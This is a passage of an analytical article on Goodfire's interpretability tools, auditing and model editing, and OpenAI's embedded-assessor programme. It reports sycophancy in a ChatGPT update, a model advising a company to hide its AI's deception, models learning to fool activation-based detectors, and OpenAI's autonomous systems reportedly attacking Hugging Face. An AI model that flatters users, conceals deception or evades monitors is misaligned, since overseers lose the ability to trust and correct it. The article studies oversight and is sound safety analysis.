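Ho named two uses for this kind of work when Botha asked about biases in open-weight models. In auditing, researchers examine a finished model for good and bad behaviour, and ideally strengthen the good and remove the bad. In model diffing, they compare two versions of a model to find what training changed, as Wang and colleagues did.

Ho's example for model diffing was sycophancy. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. Ho wrote in his July 2025 essay for Goodfire that OpenAI had tested the update before release, but only users' reports revealed the problem. On the podcast he said that model diffing "should be able to detect" such changes, but he did not claim that anyone had used it to detect this one.

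Huang asked whether OpenAI could one day have a dial for sycophancy that runs from 0 to 100. Ho instead talked about the cause, saying that people want to hear what they want to hear, so a model trained on users' preferences learns to flatter them. If he is right, better tools could reveal the flattery sooner, but the company would still have to decide how much to remove when its users like it.

When Huang asked about nationalist bias in foreign models, Ho conceded that it is "relatively easy" to remove much of the propaganda from a DeepSeek model by tuning it or adding training data. Ordinary training methods therefore mostly fix this problem. Interpretability could still help find what remains, since a model that no longer repeats propaganda when asked directly may still have the same bias in less obvious places.

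An audit that finds nothing is harder to trust than one that finds a problem. According to ZURB's *You can see inside the model now*, Tom McGrath of Goodfire warned that something may be present in a model even if it does not show up, and that auditing needs more of a guarantee. Ho still expects demand for audits. When Botha asked how long it would be before a court called Ho to explain why a model had done something, he said a few years and predicted some big AI failures before then.

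### From surgery to engineering

Ho's claims about editing have changed more than his claims about reading. In August 2024 he told VentureBeat that users of Goodfire's tools could make "very precise changes" to a model. By April 2025 he was calling intervention crude. In July he told Sequoia's hosts that Goodfire had not "quite cracked" surgical edits that produce a usable new model without side effects. In April 2026 he described precision as a goal, saying in MIT Technology Review's *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* that Goodfire wanted to "turn training models into precision engineering".

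The mathematics of steering shows why precise edits are hard. To strengthen a concept with direction *d*, a researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the model's activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The edit changes the reading for any other concept, with direction *e*, by α(*d* · *e*), where the dot multiplies the two lists as before. That reading stays the same only if *d* · *e* is zero.

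In the earlier example of three concepts sharing two dimensions, each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. Suppose only the second concept is present, with a reading of 1, and a researcher adds the first at strength 1. The reading for the second concept drops to 0.5, although the researcher didn't intend to change it. Overlaps in real models are usually much smaller, but there are far more concepts, and later layers respond to the changed activations in ways this calculation doesn't capture.

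Paint with Ember, the demonstration Ho described on the podcast, avoids much of this difficulty. It extracts concepts such as dragon wings, an ocean or a pyramid from an image model. The user paints a concept onto part of a canvas, and the software changes the model's activations for that part only. Users can see at once whether the edit worked, and a spoiled picture does no harm. The edit also applies only to that picture, whereas a safety repair has to hold for every later use of the model, including uses nobody has checked.

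### Three examples from Silico

Silico works on individual neurons as well as larger groups. A developer can see which inputs activate a neuron, trace its connections to earlier and later neurons, and adjust the parameters attached to it. MIT Technology Review describes a neuron in the open-weight model Qwen 3 linked to the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Activating the neuron made the model present its answers as explicit moral dilemmas, but this is not yet a precise way to control the model. "When this neuron's active, all sorts of weird things happen," Ho said.

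In an example closer to a real safety problem, Goodfire's team told a model about a company whose AI deceives people 0.3% of the time, affecting 200 million users, and asked if the company should make this public. The model advised against it because disclosure would hurt the business. When the researchers strengthened neurons associated with transparency and disclosure, the answer changed to yes nine times out of ten. Ho said the model "already had the ethical reasoning circuitry", but that its assessment of the commercial risk had outweighed it.

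The result shows that these neurons affect the answer, but Ho's explanation needs more support. Strengthening a model's concept of disclosure might make it recommend disclosure whatever the question. Researchers could ask the edited model whether a hospital should publish its patients' names, which would help distinguish better ethical judgment from a general push towards disclosure. They would also need to check what else the edit changed, and whether strengthening unrelated neurons could flip the answer too. The easiest comparison is with a prompt that tells the model to put honesty before profit. If the prompt also works nine times out of ten, researchers have learned something about the model from the edit but haven't gained a better way to control it. The article mentions none of these tests. If "nine out of 10" means ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%.

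The third example is that many models mistakenly treat 9.11 as greater than 9.9. Inspecting a model's internals might show that neurons associated with the Bible are influencing the answer, since verse 9.11 comes after verse 9.9, or that the model is reading the numbers as software versions, which follow the same order. Developers could then retrain the model not to use its "Bible" neurons when doing mathematics.

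This is the most convincing of the three uses, although the article presents the repair as a possibility, not as something already done. The wrong answer alone does not reveal where the confusion comes from. If developers knew the source, they would know which training data to change. They could also easily check the repair by testing whether the model gets other decimals right and still puts Bible verses in the correct order.

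### Changing what a model learns

Goodfire would now rather prevent faults during training than remove them later. McGrath sets out the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which uses emergent misalignment as a reason for it. The method begins by asking which features a piece of training text would change. For each feature, Goodfire calculates

score = average over the text of *f* × (*d* · *g*)

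Here *f* is the feature's strength at a given word, *d* is its direction, and *g* is the gradient, which shows how a small change in the activations at that word would change the model's error. McGrath's example is a text in which the model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. If the mathematical and pirate features both score high, the developer can see that the model is about to learn both. Ideally the developer could keep the mathematics and refuse the pirate talk.

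Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. Similarly, a model trained to satisfy a detector that reads its activations may learn to fool the detector instead of behaving better. In its hallucination work, Goodfire ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model, which training cannot change. McGrath reports that this reduced hallucinations and that the detector could still spot them in the trained model.

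Reading and editing models can interfere with each other, which matters a great deal for Ho's argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has discussed using interpretability as a final test of whether a model is safe, but a tool that developers have already used to shape the model is no longer an independent test. McGrath calls this "a real tension" and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That would help only if the testing tools could still catch a model that had learned to get past the training tools. On The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam was fairly optimistic about monitoring but said developers will ultimately have to control what models learn.

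Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told MIT Technology Review that Silico looks useful but objected to the word "engineering". "In reality, they are adding precision to the alchemy," he said. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* offers customers "the precision of written software". Bereska's description is more accurate for now, because engineers can usually predict what a change will do, and McGrath admits that Goodfire's current techniques shape only "relatively simple behaviors".

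There has been some progress towards Ho's goal since then. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and their training data, described a project in which Goodfire predicted how training would change a model's behaviour. Goodfire also traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that kept the training's broader gains. Repeating such predictions on many models would be a good answer to Bereska.

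### A race with capability

Ho thinks there is little time to learn to understand AI models. On the podcast, he agreed with Amodei that interpretability is in a race with AI capability, and that people need to understand models before there is what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a data center". Ho was harsher in February 2026, when he used the words "quite reckless" in a remark to Bloomberg, as reported by PYMNTS.

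Ho asked about relying on something nobody understands. Botha had already given one answer, which is that people have often done so, and often successfully. Ho's complaint is more persuasive when it is about speed. He told MIT Technology Review about a "widening gap" between how well people understand models and how widely companies deploy them. He also said that the dominant feeling in every major laboratory is that scale will lead to artificial general intelligence "and nothing else matters". He was exaggerating, since the same article lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the leaders in interpretability.

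If safety research is in a race with AI capabilities, Goodfire is helping both sides. On its page for Silico, its main product, Goodfire says that what makes a model interpretable also makes it "more capable", and it offers customers models that learn more from less data. A developer could use the same tool to find a dangerous fault or to build a stronger model sooner. Huang and Botha did not ask Ho which of these his customers would mostly do.

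## Ho's case for an independent interpretability company

### Who pays, and for what

In April 2025, Ho told Fast Company that Fortune 500 companies were asking Goodfire how the language models they used were "thinking" and how to correct faulty reasoning. He said many people in business still saw a model as ordinary software that someone could reprogram when it gave a wrong answer. Goodfire earned revenue by sending teams to clients to help them understand and control their models' outputs. The article gives no revenue figure and names none of these companies.

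Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, who was joining Goodfire's board, gave Fast Company a more specific reason to buy interpretability tools. Das said some uses in law and finance were "just not feasible" because nobody could say why a model made a particular decision. Those uses demand a lot of a young technique, since a bank that refuses someone a loan needs a correct explanation of that one decision, and an incomplete account of the model could omit the deciding factor.

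On Sequoia Capital's podcast three months later, Botha asked when the research would be ready for real-world use. Ho said it already was, for "very early applications", and gave the example of the Arc Institute's work with Goodfire on the DNA model Evo 2. He likes what he calls "narrowly superhuman" models, which are better than people at one task, because they may have learned something about the world that people don't know.

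Fast Company wrote that this project "uncovered unique biological concepts", but the Evo 2 study reports no such concepts. The project is good evidence that a respected institute wanted Goodfire's help. Goodfire's later work with Ai2, which traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, is closer to what a business would want to buy. But Ai2 is also a research institute, so neither project shows what a bank or insurer would get for its money.

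Ho himself sees a much wider market. He told Huang that interpretability can probably help whenever a developer would prefer to look inside a model, such as when choosing training data. A developer could check which data surprises the model before training on it, since surprising data may teach the model the most. The buyer in this case trains models, whereas most Fortune 500 companies only use them.

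### From field teams to Silico

Goodfire has sold software since Ember, but that platform offered only a small part of what the company's researchers could do, and clients needed the researchers themselves for the rest.

Ho told MIT Technology Review in April 2026 that AI agents "are now strong enough to do a lot of the interpretability work" that Goodfire's staff had been doing. He said customers could not use such a platform on their own until agents could do this. Silico therefore combines many of Goodfire's in-house techniques with agents that do much of the complicated work. Goodfire says Silico is the first off-the-shelf tool to cover every stage of model development, from building a data set to training the model.

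The intended buyers are smaller firms and research teams that want to build a model or adapt an open-weight one. Ho said that if training a model becomes more like building software, many more companies could design models for their own needs. Bereska, who objected to Goodfire's talk of engineering, agreed that tools like Silico could help firms build more trustworthy models.

Goodfire sets Silico's price separately for each customer and would not give MIT Technology Review any details. Ember's price was public. Negotiated prices are common for business software, but they make it hard for an outsider to judge how far Goodfire has moved from services to a product, because a customer who pays a large fee for Silico may still be paying partly for experts.

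Another problem is that agents handed this work might misdiagnose a model's errors. In the 9.11 example, an agent might blame "Bible" neurons when the real cause was software version numbers. An experienced researcher would know how to test that explanation, but a small firm that bought Silico because it had no such researcher might accept it and retrain its model to fix the wrong thing.

Agents could also weaken Goodfire's position. Botha joked on the podcast that Goodfire had "unfairly" gathered the field's talent, and Ho agreed that the team was its great strength. Some of Goodfire's competitors build agents, and if those agents can now do much of the team's work, its expertise is less scarce. Goodfire would then have to rely on better methods or on experience with a wider range of models.

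Silico also works only if the user can see a model's activations and parameters. As MIT Technology Review points out, most people won't be able to use it on ChatGPT or Gemini. To use Silico, a company that rents a closed model would have to switch to an open-weight one, or its supplier would have to bring Goodfire in. Goodfire therefore needs the agreement of the laboratories that own many of the most widely used models before it can work on them.

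### Why not inside a laboratory?

Huang asked Ho why a separate company should work on interpretability. She said it seemed like "core functionality" for any company that builds large models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI already had interpretability teams.

Ho was generous about these competitors. Earlier in the conversation he had praised the "great work" of academic labs, though his example was Anthropic, a company. He then named Google DeepMind's team and called Goodfire one of the newer entrants, but he named no university group. OpenAI came up mainly as the place where the field began, and Huang was the one who mentioned its current team. Ho didn't claim that Goodfire was ahead of any of them, and he told Huang that researchers inside a laboratory can make "incredible progress".

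Ho said that a laboratory's researchers usually study their own company's models, while Goodfire studies language, image, video and genomics models with different architectures and can combine what it learns from all of them. He also said that the field needs a third party's perspective, and that many of his staff had joined because they agreed.

Some evidence supports the argument from breadth. Goodfire has used sparse autoencoders on both language and DNA models, and Cammarata's essay drew on both image and language networks. But laboratories can also study other people's models, as the Anthropic fellows did with Meta's Llama.

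Ho's belief that different networks develop similar circuits further weakens the argument. If he is right, a laboratory can learn most of what it needs from its own models, and if he is wrong, lessons from a DNA model may be of little use for a chatbot. Studying many models is most valuable while nobody knows whether he is right, because comparing them is the way to find out. That is roughly the position today, so Ho has a reasonable case for comparative research, but this research doesn't require a separate company.

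Laboratories have full access to their own models, an advantage that Ho did not discuss. The best evidence that looking inside a model can reveal a fault before tests do came from OpenAI's researchers, who found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. They had the model's activations and a version of it that had never been through safety training. Goodfire could not have done that experiment on GPT-4o without OpenAI's permission.

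The argument for a third party is stronger, although Ho gave no reasons for it in the interview. A laboratory that has spent a great deal on a model wants to release it, and its own researchers may find it hard to stop the release. When Botha asked about testifying in court, Ho said the expert might be himself or "somebody at a big lab". A court would surely trust an outsider more if the laboratory were the defendant. But it would also ask whether the outsider had been working for the laboratory, and anyone who sells both audits and repairs faces the same question. Accountancy firms have this conflict when they sell consulting to the companies they audit.

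By April 2026 Ho was contrasting Goodfire more sharply with the laboratories, telling MIT Technology Review that only scale matters to them. That ignores their interpretability teams. Even when Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse-engineering, it turned to practical safety work rather than to scaling.

Ho did say "dominant feeling", though, and he may be right in that sense, since a company can have an excellent interpretability team and still put nearly all its money into larger models. Fast Company called it an open question whether the big laboratories invest enough in interpretability, and they would have to publish what they spend to answer it. If a laboratory does spend too little, that doesn't prove an outside company would do the work better, and it could equally be a reason for the laboratory to spend more.

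Guide Labs, another company in the field, builds models to be interpretable from the start. Goodfire and the laboratories instead assume that an ordinary model is trained first and that researchers then work out what it learned. If Guide Labs' approach succeeds, there will be much less need for an interpreter model or for Silico's agents. But customers have to adopt a new kind of model, whereas Goodfire can work with the models they already have. The two approaches have become more similar since Goodfire began trying to shape what models learn during training.

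### Anthropic's investment and OpenAI's approach

Anthropic joined Goodfire's funding round in April 2025, and Ho told Huang he thought it was Anthropic's first investment in any company. Amodei said in a statement to Fast Company that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. When Huang asked how the two companies worked together, Ho said they shared the view that interpretability is urgent, but he didn't describe any joint projects or terms.

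Anthropic's investment gives Ho's case some support, because Anthropic already had one of the strongest interpretability teams in the world, led by Olah, and still thought an outside company was worth funding. But it also meant that Goodfire took money from a company whose models it might one day have to judge, and which competes with other possible clients.

One of those competitors, OpenAI, approached Goodfire the following year. According to The Information, OpenAI's staff spent part of the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times and explored buying it for more than $5 billion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks were about "a possible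 acquisition or partnership", and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

OpenAI has its own interpretability team, but it looked for outside help with a serious problem in its own models. This is the best evidence so far that there is demand for Goodfire's work. It fits Huang's objection equally well, because OpenAI considered bringing the whole company in-house.

The reason the talks ended is known only at second hand. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be "more valuable otherwise", which could mean more useful to the world or worth more money. Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge the motive.

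If the report is right, Goodfire turned down an offer of about four times its last valuation. That would be much stronger evidence of a commitment to independence than anything Ho said on a podcast, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because founders who expected the company's price to keep rising would also have refused. Ho gave his fullest explanation of why he wants to stay independent in July 2025, about a year before the talks.

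### Working inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Apollo, METR and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

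The agreement removes the main limit on Goodfire's business, since the company can now look inside models that are closed to everyone else. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that, depending on the assessment, assessors may be given model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code and training data, and may talk to its researchers. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals.

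Several safety researchers thought the access fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be properly allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx explained why conversations with staff matter: "They tell you what you’re missing." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

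These limits affect everyone in the programme, but Goodfire also has a different kind of role. According to OpenAI, Goodfire will mainly do "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and its findings are primarily to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. Apollo will instead judge specific claims about, for example, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether anyone would detect it. Mowshowitz wrote that Goodfire's part "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help.

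That criticism is fair as a description of the work. A company that helps debug a training run has a stake in the result, so it would be a poor choice to certify the finished model. McGrath had already warned about using the same techniques for both jobs. The criticism doesn't establish who pays, and OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role, as Mowshowitz quotes it, doesn't mention a fee.

The other assessors have more independent arrangements. Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it and its staff will take no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, can ask for redactions, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models used only internally. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive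 the unredacted report.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and has negotiated protection for unwelcome findings. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee and can't establish it independently, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so.

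OpenAI has made a looser commitment on Goodfire's behalf, that it will "publish learnings and findings as the collaboration progresses". That could mean a frank account of what went wrong in a training run, or a series of technical posts about methods that worked. OpenAI's rules for the programme also cover conflicts of interest, and Goodfire has two large ones. One of its investors is a direct competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI recently considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire might be too harsh because of its investor or too kind because of OpenAI's interest in buying it, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

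Formal rights may not be enough. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment, which might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models could act against users. The public knows about this because Apollo was free to describe it.
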